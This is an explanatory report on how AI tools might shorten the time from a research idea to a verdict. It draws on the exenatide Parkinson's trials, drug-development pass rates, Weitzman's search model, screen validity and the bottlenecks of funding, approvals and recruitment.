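# How AI could shorten the time from a research idea to evidence on whether it works

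## The steps between an idea and a verdict

Research consists largely of proposing ideas and finding out which are wrong. A chemist suspects that a new compound will speed up a reaction, or a neurologist suspects that a diabetes drug will slow a brain disease. Most such ideas fail, and checking them usually takes months or years. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now help with much of this work. Language models search papers and suggest hypotheses, specialised models predict how molecules behave, and software directs laboratory robots. How much time these tools could save depends on how long each step takes, which is easiest to see in research done without them.

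A test is any experiment, trial, computation or proof check whose result bears on whether an idea works. A verdict is evidence strong enough for the people who hold the idea to decide whether to continue with it or drop it. Reaching a verdict can take several tests, as it did for the drug exenatide.

### A diabetes drug for Parkinson's disease

Exenatide mimics GLP-1, a gut hormone that prompts the body to release insulin when blood sugar is high. Regulators licensed it for type 2 diabetes in 2006. Brain cells also respond to GLP-1, which suggested that exenatide might help treat Parkinson's disease. In Parkinson's, the cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger needed for movement, slowly die. Existing drugs make up for the missing dopamine but don't slow the death of these cells.

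In early work, Harkavyi, Abuirmeileh and colleagues (2008) injected one of two toxins into rats' brains to imitate the disease and gave the drug seven days later. They reported in *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor stimulation reverses key deficits in distinct rodent models* that it reversed key deficits. Other laboratories saw protective effects in cell cultures and animals. The literature already contained a plausible mechanism and extensive safety data from diabetic patients, so a team at University College London (UCL) could go straight to testing the drug in people with Parkinson's.

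Choosing the test was harder because the disease progresses slowly, no simple measure tracks the dying cells, and a drug can improve movement for a while without saving any of them. The UCL team had assessors rate each patient's movement on a standard scale, where a higher score means worse symptoms. It treated patients for 48 weeks, stopped the drug, and rated them again 12 weeks later, on the reasoning that a purely symptomatic benefit would have worn off by then. The comparison group received no injections, not even a placebo, because a hospital pharmacy can disguise a tablet but not an injection device, as Barker, Stacy and Brundin (2013) explain in *A new approach to disease-modifying drug trials in Parkinson's disease*. Vijiaratnam, Girges and colleagues (2021) report in *Exenatide once weekly over 2 years as a potential disease-modifying treatment* that, among 45 patients, those on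 exenatide scored 4.9 points better than the comparison group at 12 months and kept an advantage after stopping the drug.

That pilot led the Michael J. Fox Foundation, a Parkinson's charity, to give the UCL neurologist Thomas Foltynie $1.98 million for a placebo-controlled trial, according to *Michael J. Fox Foundation awards grant for Exenatide research* (Edinburgh Parkinson's). The manufacturers supplied the drug free. An ethics committee approved the trial in November 2013, according to its entry in the ISRCTN public register of clinical trials, *A trial of Exenatide for the treatment of moderate severity Parkinson's disease* (2014), and the first patient joined in June 2014. Such delays are ordinary. Blekhman, a working scientist, puts the wait from application to award for successful biomedical grants at 12 to 18 months in the blog essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*.

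The second trial enrolled 62 patients at one hospital. At 60 weeks, after 48 weeks on the drug and 12 weeks off it, the exenatide group was 3.5 points ahead of the placebo group, according to *Exenatide once weekly versus placebo in Parkinson's disease* (2017). The p-value was 0.03, meaning a drug with no effect would produce a gap at least this large in about 3 of 100 such trials.

A larger trial then had to repeat the result. The project began in March 2018, but the drug and placebo arrived late, and the first patient joined only in January 2020 (ISRCTN, *Phase 3 trial of exenatide for Parkinson's disease*, 2019). Covid-19 slowed recruitment, which closed in April 2022 because the drug was reaching its expiry date. The team had wanted to treat each patient for three years, but chose 96 weeks after consulting six patients, who said they would accept injecting a placebo for two years at most.

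In February 2025, Vijiaratnam, Girges and colleagues published the result in *Exenatide once a week versus placebo as a potential disease-modifying treatment*. The trial followed 194 patients at six hospitals. Scores worsened by 5.7 points on exenatide and 4.5 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result came nearly seventeen years after the rat paper. The three trials lasted 60, 60 and 96 weeks per patient, about four years in total. Most of the rest went to raising money, getting approvals, waiting for supplies, recruiting, analysing and publishing, and to periods when no trial was running. Recruitment for the last trial took 27 months, longer than the treatment itself.

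### Three kinds of verdict

People who ask whether exenatide "works" for Parkinson's may be asking about feasibility, effect or value. Feasibility is whether patients can take the drug for a year and doctors can measure what happens. Effect is whether the drug slows the disease. Value is whether it is worth the money and years needed to develop it into a licensed treatment.

The pilot showed little beyond feasibility. Barker and colleagues, who admired it, wrote that it clearly showed patients could tolerate the drug and that a team could run such a trial cheaply. They saw only a signal of an effect worth pursuing, since patients knew they were getting a promising new injection and might have improved for that reason. But they doubted that a placebo effect explained all of the improvement, because it should have faded in the final weeks, when patients knew they had stopped injecting, and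 it had not. This argument was reasonable, but the 2025 result went against it.

The rat experiments had been narrower still. They showed that the drug could help a rodent brain shortly after a dose of poison, not that it could slow a disease that takes decades to run its course in people. Even the placebo-controlled trial of 2017 could not establish whether exenatide acted on the disease itself or gave unusually long-lasting relief, as its investigators acknowledged. By 2025, testing had shown for the third time that the treatment was feasible, with serious adverse events in 9% of the exenatide group and 11% of the placebo group. But it found no effect, and therefore no value, at least for Parkinson's patients in general.

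A drug can also fail on value alone. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collects six decades of published figures on why drugs fail in human trials. On average, 77% of failures had biological causes, such as weak effect or toxicity. The rest had strategic, economic or undisclosed causes, and some of the undisclosed ones may well have been biological.

### How long the stages take and how many candidates pass

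Drug development without AI is better documented than almost any other kind of research. A candidate goes through nonclinical testing, in the laboratory and in animals, and then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests mainly for safety, phase 2 for signs of effect in a modest number of patients, and phase 3 for confirmation in a larger number. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time and the pass rate for each stage from data covering 2000 to 2018. Drugs for the central nervous system, which include Parkinson's treatments, take longer than average to develop and fail more often.

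| Stage | Months until next stage starts, all drugs | Months, nervous system drugs | Share that passes, all drugs | Share that passes, nervous system drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 31.2 | 31.2 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 32.1 | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 30.8 | 65.5% | 55.9% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 21.0 | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| Whole path | 117.1 | 126.8 | 8.5% | 6.7% |

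The months add up to just under ten years for all drugs and ten and a half for nervous system drugs. Each of the three phases of human trials lasts longer than the table shows because it overlaps with the next stage. An average phase 2, for example, takes 34 months from beginning to end. At these pass rates, of 100 candidates that start nonclinical testing, 68 reach phase 1, 41 reach phase 2, 15 reach phase 3, and eight or nine win approval. Phase 2 removes the largest share because a drug usually first has to show an effect in patients there.

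These rates imply that about 87% of candidates entering phase 1 fail. Filipova and colleagues found failure rates between roughly 80% and 91% in every period since the 1960s, so the figure is not specific to one data set or decade.

Cycle time is how long one round of proposing, testing and interpreting takes. For exenatide, the round from publication of the pilot to publication of the 2017 trial took about four years, and the next round, which ended in 2025, took another seven and a half. The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that pass. About one in three nervous system drugs pass phase 2, and exenatide was one of them.

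The base rate is the share of ideas of a given kind that work, and it depends heavily on what counts as the same kind. An average nervous system drug entering phase 3 has roughly even odds of approval, since 55.9% pass the trials and 87% of those pass review. But Vijiaratnam and colleagues noted in their protocol that no treatment slowed Parkinson's disease, and judged against that record, the odds for exenatide were much worse than even. HealthDay's *Ozempic-Type Drug Fails To Slow Parkinson's, Study Finds* reports that Foltynie told *The New York Times* after the result that his team had expected a positive one.

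### When an early test misleads

A screen is a cheap, imperfect test that researchers use to decide which ideas go on to an expensive one. For exenatide, they used rat studies to decide whether to run the pilot, the pilot to decide on phase 2, and phase 2 to decide on phase 3. A screen passes some ideas that don't work and rejects some that do, and its cost affects which ideas researchers test at all.

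A false positive is a bad idea that passes a test. The 2017 trial looks like one. It had 62 patients, compared with an average of 243 in phase 2 trials of nervous system drugs, and in a small trial a few unusual patients can create a difference between the groups. The later trial's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a benefit of about 1.6 points to a harm of about 3.4. That rules out a benefit as large as the 3.5 points seen in 2017, but not one of about a point. The comparison is inexact because the two trials measured the effect at different times, one after a break from the drug and one during treatment.

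A false negative is a good idea that fails a test, and some researchers think the 2025 result is one. Hölscher (2026), in *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties in Alzheimer’s and Parkinson’s*, argues that exenatide helps only patients whose bodies have begun to respond poorly to insulin. Based on a blood-sugar marker, 32% of participants in the 2017 trial were in that group, compared with 17% in the later trial, so averaging across all participants could have hidden a real benefit. Hölscher is affiliated with a drug company and has designed rival drugs of this type. The evidence is a conference abstract on a subgroup that analysts chose after they knew the overall result.

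A further reason for caution is that one such subgroup finding has already disappointed. After the 2017 trial, a similar search found the best outcomes in younger patients who had had the disease for less time. By Hölscher's own figures, the 2025 participants had a shorter average time since diagnosis, 4.3 years compared with about six, but they did no better on the drug than on placebo. Vijiaratnam and colleagues leave room for trials in selected patients, and only a trial that recruits such patients from the start could show whether Hölscher is right.

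Predictive validity is how well an early test predicts the result that finally matters. Exenatide passed in rats, in the pilot and in phase 2, then failed, but one drug is not enough to estimate how often that happens. More broadly, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) found that about one in twenty treatments tested in animals is eventually approved for people.

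Researchers disagree about why so few treatments tested in animals win approval. According to *The 5% Problem* (2026), some take the low approval rate as proof that animal experiments have outlived their usefulness, while others defend animal research as indispensable in particular fields. Filipova and colleagues, several of whom belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments, argue that the high failure rate supports human-based methods. Groenen objected that persistent failure does not show that animal models are the root cause, and the team replied in *Six decades of evidence* (2026) that it had never proposed a single cause. Groenen has a point, because an approval rate does not separate the possible causes. A treatment can miss approval because the animal results were misleading, because the human trial used the wrong dose or the wrong patients, or because the money ran out.

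Early tests in humans can mislead in the same way. Two trials tested semaglutide, a relative of exenatide, in about 3,800 people with Alzheimer's disease. Hölscher reports that several markers of the disease in spinal fluid improved, but performance on cognitive tests did not. A screen based on those markers would have passed the drug. Hölscher attributes the failure to how little semaglutide gets into the brain, but that explanation does not fit exenatide, which he counts among the drugs that get in relatively well.

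### Other fields, and where AI could come in

Materials research goes through similar steps, without patients or trial phases. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how a chemist looking for a new catalyst faces a practically endless list of possible structures, each costly to make and test. A structure that scores well in a computer search is only a lead until somebody makes it and measures it. The same three kinds of verdict apply: whether anyone can make the compound, whether it speeds up the reaction, and whether a factory could produce it at a sensible price. Stage-by-stage pass rates are much harder to compile than for drugs, because drug trials leave public records, while the record of a failed synthesis usually stays in a laboratory notebook.

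Laboratory work can be slow even when it involves no patients or regulators. Google DeepMind notes that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London needed most of a decade to work out how one family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance.

AI tools could be used at four points in this sequence. They could propose ideas, for instance by searching the literature on a disease and suggesting an existing drug that nobody has tried against it. They could rank untested ideas by their estimated chance of success or expected value, so that a charity with money for one trial knows which to fund. They could design or run the test, for instance by calculating how many patients a trial needs or directing the robots that carry out an experiment. And they could analyse the results, such as brain scans and movement scores, as they come in.

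## How cheaper tests and better ranking change the hit rate

Some AI tools change which ideas researchers test by making tests cheaper or by ranking untested ideas. A cheap robot lets a chemist test compounds that weren't worth a week of work by hand, while a good ranking lets the chemist skip most of them. Economic theory shows how each change affects the number of tests, the number of successes and the hit rate, which don't always rise or fall together.

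### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a test costs c, an idea that works is worth π, and p is the chance that the idea works. On average the test returns p × π, so it covers its cost when p is at least c/π. *Superhuman science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) applies this rule to AI. It describes research as a search through a vast number of combinations, such as possible molecules, in which AI predicts which combinations will work and people run the tests. It assumes that researchers care only about the average return, which fits a large drug company better than a doctoral student who needs one experiment to succeed.

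Take a laboratory with 100 ideas. Ten have a 50% chance of working, 90 have a 5% chance, and each success is worth 10.

| | Test costs 1 | Test costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance worth testing (c/π) | 10% | 4% |
| Ideas tested | 10 | 100 |
| Expected successes | 5 | 9.5 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 9.5% |
| Total spending on tests | 10 | 40 |
| Spending per success | 2 | 4.2 |
| Value of successes minus spending | 40 | 55 |

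After the price cut, the laboratory makes almost twice as many discoveries and ends up with more value, even though it looks worse on two common measures, with a much lower hit rate and twice the cost per success. Testing only its ten best ideas at the lower price would have left it with 46. Testing the 90 long shots as well raises that to 55, because they bring in 45 and cost 36 to test.

A laboratory can make more discoveries while its hit rate falls. It can also raise its hit rate from 9.5% to 50% by dropping its long shots, and lose almost half its successes. Readers therefore can't learn much about an AI tool from its hit rate unless they also know how many ideas were tested.

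### Weitzman's boxes

The threshold rule suits cases where every success adds value. Often a researcher needs only one success, such as a single cheap process for making a chemical. The first good result can then end the search, so the order of testing matters a great deal. Martin Weitzman solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), using the example of Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. She knows the odds of each possible reward in a box, but not which reward it holds. She pays a fee to open each box, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

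Her best strategy is to score every box and open them from the highest score down, stopping when the best reward in hand exceeds the score of every box still closed. A box's score, which Weitzman called its reservation price, is the guaranteed reward that would leave her indifferent between taking that reward at once and opening the box with the reward to fall back on.

For an idea that either works or fails, with no penalty for delay, the score z solves p × π + (1 − p) × z − c = z, so z = π − c/p. The term c/p is the average spending on tests per success among such ideas, including tests that fail. The score is zero or more exactly when p is at least c/π, so it already includes the threshold rule. If all ideas have the same payoff and cost, ranking by z means testing the ideas most likely to work first.

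When payoffs differ, the best project to try first can be one that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one new technology. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing alpha alone has an expected value of 55.5, and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper, quicker and safer, with higher average savings. Even so, the firm does slightly better by starting with omega, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

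A test can end the search only if it turns out well. If omega succeeds, the firm never has to pay for alpha. If omega fails, the firm can still try alpha, so how bad the failure would be doesn't affect which project it should test first.

### Why long shots gain

Better predictions can move long shots up the list. If a test costs 1, a safe idea with a payoff of 10 and a 50% chance of success scores 10 − 1/0.5 = 8, and a risky idea with a payoff of 28 and a 5% chance scores 28 − 1/0.05 = 8. If a better prediction tool raises the estimated chances to 60% and 6%, the safe idea's score rises to 8.3, while the risky idea's rises to 11.3, even though its estimated chance went up by only one percentage point rather than ten.

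This happens because a risky idea's score includes a larger deduction for failed tests, 20 against 2 in this example, so the same proportional improvement raises its score by more. Cheaper tests have the same effect. If the cost falls to 0.5 and the chances stay at 50% and 5%, the safe idea scores 9 and the risky one 18. Agrawal and colleagues infer that AI prediction could lead to more radical innovations being tested. A laboratory that followed the rule would also have a lower hit rate on its first tests in each search.

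The argument holds only if the budget allows more tests after a failure. Weitzman pointed out that his rule breaks down when the searcher can open only some of the boxes. With money for a single test, the sensible choice is the idea with the highest average return after costs. The safe idea returns 4 on average and the risky one 0.4, and with better predictions the figures are 5 and 0.7. A charity that can pay for one Parkinson's trial is in this position, so better prediction alone would not lead it to choose a riskier idea. The rule also doesn't favour every long shot, because a good tool raises the estimates for a few of them and lowers the rest.

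### What better ranking does to the number of tests

Agrawal and colleagues describe the quality of a prediction tool with a single number, β. Suppose that G of N possible ideas would work, and that the tool lists all N from most to least promising. At β = 0 the list is random, and every idea on it has the base rate, G/N, as its chance of working. As β rises, the chances near the top of the list go up and those further down fall. In the limit the first G ideas are certain to work and the rest certain to fail. For the idea at position r, the formula is

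p = 1 / (1 + K × e^(β(r − G − 1))), where K = (N − G)/G.

They chose this curve for convenience and don't claim that real tools follow it, but it shows how the number of worthwhile tests changes with accuracy. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 ideas would work and a test costs a tenth of the payoff. An idea then needs at least a 10% chance of working to be worth testing.

| Accuracy (β) | Chance that the top idea works | Ideas worth testing | Expected successes |
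|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 96% | 6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | Over 99% | 8 | 7.0 |

Between the first row and the second, the top idea's chance of working improves fiftyfold, but the number of tests stays the same. Soon afterwards, a modest gain in accuracy leads to more tests. A prediction tool can therefore improve for years with no visible effect on discoveries and then seem to start working suddenly. The hit rate also rises with the number of tests, from 13% to 59% to 87%, whereas cheaper tests lowered it.

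Better ranking increases the number of tests here because each success is worth having whatever else succeeds, and because the break-even chance is above the base rate. Agrawal and colleagues assume the second condition holds, since good ideas are rare in a vast search. When tests are cheap enough to run on every idea, better ranking reduces the number of tests instead. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 ideas, suppose a tool can split the 90 long shots into nine with a 41% chance of success and 81 with a 1% chance. If each test costs 1, better ranking raises the number of tests from 10 to 19 and expected successes from 5 to 8.7. If each test costs 0.4, it cuts the number of tests from 100 to 19. The laboratory loses just under one expected success, but the value left after testing costs rises from 55 to 79.

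If one success is enough, better ranking can reduce the number of tests for another reason. When several tests run at once, an extra test helps only if all the others fail. Suppose a company wants one molecule for one job, a success is worth 10, and each test costs 1. It has four candidates, each with a 30% chance of working. The fourth test has a 10.3% chance of being the only success, which makes it worth slightly more than it costs, so the company tests all four and has a 76% chance of finding a molecule that works. Now suppose a better tool rates the same four at 80%, 30%, 5% and 5%. Testing the second candidate as well as the first would raise the chance of success by only 6 percentage points (20% × 30%), which is worth less than the test costs. The company therefore tests only the first and has an 80% chance of success. If each test cost 4, the better tool would instead increase the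 number of tests from zero to one, because a 30% chance of success is worth only 3 and an 80% chance is worth 8.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023, published in *Research Policy* in 2024), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl study searches that test one candidate at a time and stop at the first success. They show that better prediction makes such a search more likely to succeed and shorter on average if it raises the chance of having found a success by every point on the list, up to where the researcher would have given up. In the example, a company that tests its four 30% candidates in turn needs 2.5 tests on average and succeeds 76% of the time. With the better ranking, it tests the 80% candidate first and tries the 30% one if that fails, so it needs 1.2 tests on average and succeeds 86% of the time. However, the average search may take longer if better predictions persuade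 researchers to continue further down the list.

Testing one idea at a time uses fewer tests but can take years longer. If each test takes a year, a company with four equally promising candidates can get its answer in one year by testing them all at once. Testing them one at a time would take two and a half years on average and save an average of 1.5 tests. Agrawal and colleagues find that running several tests at once is better when tests are slow, and running them in sequence is better when they are fast. They also find that sequential testing gains more from further increases in speed. Good ranking reduces the trade-off between time and number of tests, since a company whose first choice usually works rarely has to wait for a second test. None of this helps without the capacity to run the tests.

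### Screens that make mistakes

So far each test has given a final answer. Most early tests are screens, and a screen's errors determine how much a pass is worth. Agrawal and colleagues work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If x is the false negative rate and y the false positive rate, an idea that started with chance p and passed the screen now has the chance

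(1 − x) × p / ((1 − x) × p + y × (1 − p)).

Suppose 1% of 10,000 ideas are good, and a screen wrongly rejects 10% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones. The screen passes 90 of the 100 good ideas and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones, so an idea that passes has only an 8% chance of being good. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would let through only 99 bad ideas and raise that chance to 48%. Cutting the false negative rate to 1% instead would raise it only to 9%. When good ideas are rare, nearly all the ideas that pass a mediocre screen are bad, so reducing false positives raises the chance that a passing idea is good far more than reducing false negatives does.

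Better ranking and better screening reinforce each other. If a prediction tool picks out a group of ideas of which 5% work, then 32% of the ideas that pass the mediocre screen will work.

The quality of the screen also affects which ideas get tested. Suppose a final test costs 20% of the payoff and the screen costs 0.1%. Without a screen, only ideas with at least a 20% chance of working are worth testing. With the mediocre screen, ideas with a starting chance of 2.8% or more are worth screening. The 1% ideas still aren't, because an 8% chance after a pass doesn't justify the final test. With the better screen, the cut-off falls to 0.4%, so the laboratory screens all 10,000 ideas, runs 189 final tests and finds 90 of the 100 good ones. The lower false positive rate makes the 1% ideas worth screening even though neither test has become cheaper.

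### Better screens against more screening

Drug companies have spent decades making screens faster. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the cost of testing compounds against proteins had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of drug selection to see how both could be true.

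In the model, every candidate has one score for its result in the screen and another for its true worth in patients. Predictive validity is the correlation between the two scores, from 0 for a useless screen to 1 for a perfect one. The company advances only the candidates with the best screening results. If it screens ten times as many, it can advance, for example, the top thousandth instead of the top hundredth. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the chosen candidates are truly good.

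When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, often improves that share more than screening ten times as many candidates. Extra screening helps only if the screen is good. With a very low correlation it achieves almost nothing, because the company is choosing more strictly by a nearly irrelevant score. The two researchers suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice amid experimental noise.

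Several mediocre screens are a poor substitute for one good one. In a version of the model where one candidate in ten is good and each screen passes the top tenth, a single screen with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two screens at 0.7 need 33, and three at 0.6 need 70. The single screen also lets through a smaller share of bad candidates than either combination. Adding a screen can make the selection worse if its results closely match those of an earlier screen but poorly predict outcomes in patients. A laboratory may take agreement between two tests as confirmation when both are wrong for the same reason.

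Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the validity of screens and disease models has declined, and that this explains part of the fall in drug productivity. They suggest that good disease models lead to good drugs, companies then lose interest in those diseases, and the diseases that remain are the ones with poor models. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, go further and place falling validity at the centre of the industry's problem. Mathematically, a small loss of validity could have cancelled a large gain in speed. Whether it did is harder to establish, because companies seldom know how well a screen correlates with the final outcome, which they learn only for the few candidates they take all the way through testing.

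Their definition of a screen is broad enough to include an experienced chemist's gut feeling, so it also includes an AI score. An AI tool can add volume by proposing or scoring a million extra molecules, or add validity by producing scores that track results in patients more closely than existing tests do. If their model is right, adding validity helps much more than adding volume in fields where current screens are poor, while adding volume could help a great deal where screens are already good.

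### Assumptions that may not hold

Researchers rarely know what a success would be worth, and a risky idea's ranking depends heavily on their estimate. If the risky idea in the earlier example is worth 24 instead of 28, its score drops from 8 to 4, and at 20 it drops to zero. The value to a company can also differ widely from the value to everyone else.

A more serious problem is bias in the predictions. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the tool's estimates are right on average, so that ideas rated at 5% work 5% of the time, a property forecasters call calibration. Suppose the laboratory's 90 long shots really have a 1% chance each, but the tool still rates them at 5%. At a test cost of 0.4, the laboratory tests them all, spends 36 and gets back 9. Including the ten best ideas, its total after costs is 19, compared with 46 if it had tested only those ten. Even a tool that ranks ideas perfectly,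 as this one does, can cause heavy losses if researchers use its estimates to decide how many to test. Experiments are needed to show how accurate such forecasts are in practice.

Weitzman also assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but in research it usually does. If one diabetes drug fails in Parkinson's disease, the estimates for its close relatives should fall. Prediction tools depend on such connections, because past results could not inform their predictions if the outcomes of different ideas were unrelated. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and avoid it by assuming that the researcher takes the current predictions as given and never runs a test just to learn from it. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a box whose contents are closely tied to others' should be opened earlier because it reveals more, but he saw no simple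 rule for such cases.

Later theorists have studied when the rule still holds. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that scores of this kind remain optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, let the searcher take a box without opening it, as a doctor might prescribe a licensed drug for a condition it hasn't been tested on. Both the best order and the best stopping point can then differ from Weitzman's.

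### Ideas unlike anything tested before

Prediction tools learn from past results, so they are least accurate where nobody has experimented. Agrawal and colleagues argue that companies will concentrate on well-explored areas, where predictions are good and success is likely. A test in an unexplored area is a worse investment for the company that pays for it, but its result, even a failure, would improve everyone's predictions. Because the company bears the cost and others share the benefit, too few such tests happen. The tools then lack data on those areas and keep ranking ideas there low. Agrawal and colleagues propose subsidizing experiments where data are sparse and rewarding the publication of failures, which are as useful as successes for training prediction tools.

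In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, AI has a mixed effect on ambitious research. Under some conditions, scientists choose projects exactly at the limit of what the AI can predict, and knowledge then grows in even steps. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect the returns from AI to vary by field. They contrast biology, where data are plentiful, with physics, where informative anomalies are scarce.

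Choosing tests for what they might teach doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) gave two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, a simulated system whose equation they had to discover. Each agent completed 32 trials. In every trial, the system had a narrow peak covering 7% of one input's range, and the starting data missed it. The agents had 12 rounds, with two new experiments in each. Choosing at random would have hit the peak region in 82% of trials. Claude hit it in 19 of the 32 (59%), and GPT in one.

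The agents tended to experiment where their best candidate equations disagreed, which is a standard way to choose informative tests. But those equations were all smooth curves that agreed across the unexplored gap, so this method gave the agents no reason to measure there. GPT followed the disagreements more closely and did worse. It made 70% of its measurements at two values of the input along which the peak was hidden, trying to separate equations whose predictions differed by less than the measurement noise.

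The agents struggled mainly because of where they chose to measure. In a larger set of 64 Claude trials, the agent found the correct equation in all ten trials where it measured at least three points inside the peak. A simple procedure that always measured the middle of the widest gap reached the peak region in all 32 trials, although it knew which input to search. Cang suggests spreading early experiments across the gaps, then concentrating on whatever looks odd. The experiment was small, with three inputs and agents that could not run code, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real laboratory.

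## Why slow steps limit the gain

So far this report has considered what tests cost in money, but they also take time, which extra money can't always shorten. AI tools already speed up much of the work around tests, such as reading papers, proposing hypotheses and analysing data. How much this shortens a project depends on how much of its time went to that work.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a system. If a step takes a share f of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole job takes (1 − f) + f/k of its former time. Blekhman applies the rule to research. If reading the literature and proposing hypotheses take 5% of a project, and AI does both 100 times faster, the project still takes 0.95 + 0.0005 = 95.05% of its former time. That saves about five weeks in a two-year project, and an infinitely fast AI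 would save less than a day more.

Blekhman chose 5% as an illustration and cites no measurement for it. The result depends heavily on this share. If thinking took half of a project, the same AI would almost halve the project's length. If it took nine-tenths, as it might in pure mathematics, the project would run about nine times faster.

### What fills the rest of a project

Blekhman's list of slower steps starts with funding. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), says that when a first application succeeds, the award usually comes 8 to 20 months after the deadline. Its advisory council meets for the second round of review about seven months after the deadline (NIAID, *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*). Staff then need more time to settle the awards, and how long this takes varies between institutes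 (NIH, 2026).

Politics can lengthen the wait for funding. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* reports that by late March 2026 the National Cancer Institute had set aside about $72 million for new research grants, compared with about $250 million by that point in earlier years. A government shutdown had delayed review meetings for months. A laboratory that uses AI to write its proposal in a day still has to wait for the same review and funding.

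Committees must also approve work on people, animals and dangerous microbes, and universities must agree terms for sharing data and materials. Blekhman says these steps take many months. In the second exenatide trial, seven months passed between ethics approval and the first patient. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases the mice must grow old before they give useful results. Recruiting patients can take years, and took 27 months in the last exenatide trial. Journals may then need months to find reviewers, and authors may spend years on revisions.

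The total time can be shorter than the sum of these durations. Scientists often apply for the next grant while the current experiment runs. Peer review mostly starts after a team has drawn its own conclusion, so it delays other researchers more than it delays the team.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules uses AI to design drugs. The other five run the machine-learning systems, make the compounds quickly, check their quality, and test them in cells and in mice. The company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. The example also shows that a company can shorten some of the slow steps on the list by paying to do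 so. But a day of tests in mice is only a screen, and would not have shown whether exenatide slowed Parkinson's disease.

Blekhman proposes that funders decide within four weeks and journals publish within two. If the argument is right, adopting AI and changing nothing else should leave the length of a laboratory's projects about the same, and faster approvals and funding should shorten them even without better AI.

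### Fewer rounds of testing

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but in research the quality of the thinking affects how much testing is needed. For example, a 100-week project might have 10 weeks of thinking and 90 weeks of testing, in six 15-week rounds.

| | Thinking (weeks) | Testing (weeks) | Total (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 90 | 90 |
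| Better choices halve the rounds | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Both | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Cutting thinking time to zero saves 10 weeks, while better choices save 45. Cutting testing time by one-ninth would also save 10 weeks. If a tool eliminates thinking time but its poor advice adds one round of testing, the project takes 105 weeks, longer than it did without AI.

A tool that ranks candidates well could plausibly halve the rounds. In the earlier example of a company with four candidate molecules, a better ranking cut the average number of tests from 2.5 to 1.2. Fewer tests save time only when they run one after another. A laboratory that runs all its tests at once saves money by dropping some, but it still waits for the slowest one left.

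The tool also has to base its better choices on evidence that exists at the time. To spare patients and doctors the last exenatide trial, it would have had to predict from the rat studies, the pilot and the 2017 result that the drug would fail. The people who ran the trial had the same results and expected the drug to work.

### What happens when ideas outnumber tests

A laboratory with more ideas than it can test has a backlog. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and 10% of ideas work. The table shows what happens if AI raises the number of proposals from 25 a year to 100.

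| Proposals a year | Tests a year | How the laboratory chooses | Successes a year | Backlog after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | At random | 2 | 15 |
| 100 | 20 | At random | 2 | 240 |
| 100 | 20 | By a ranking that puts half the good ideas in the top fifth | 5 | 240 |
| 100 | 40 | At random | 4 | 180 |
| 100, of which the extra 75 have a 2% chance | 20 | At random | 0.8 | 240 |

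Quadrupling the number of proposals achieves nothing by itself. It does harm if the laboratory tests ideas in the order they arrive, because an idea proposed at the end of the third year joins a queue that will take 12 years to clear. The outcome in the last row is worse still. If the AI's ideas are weaker than the scientists' own and nobody can tell them apart, the laboratory tests bad ideas in place of good ones.

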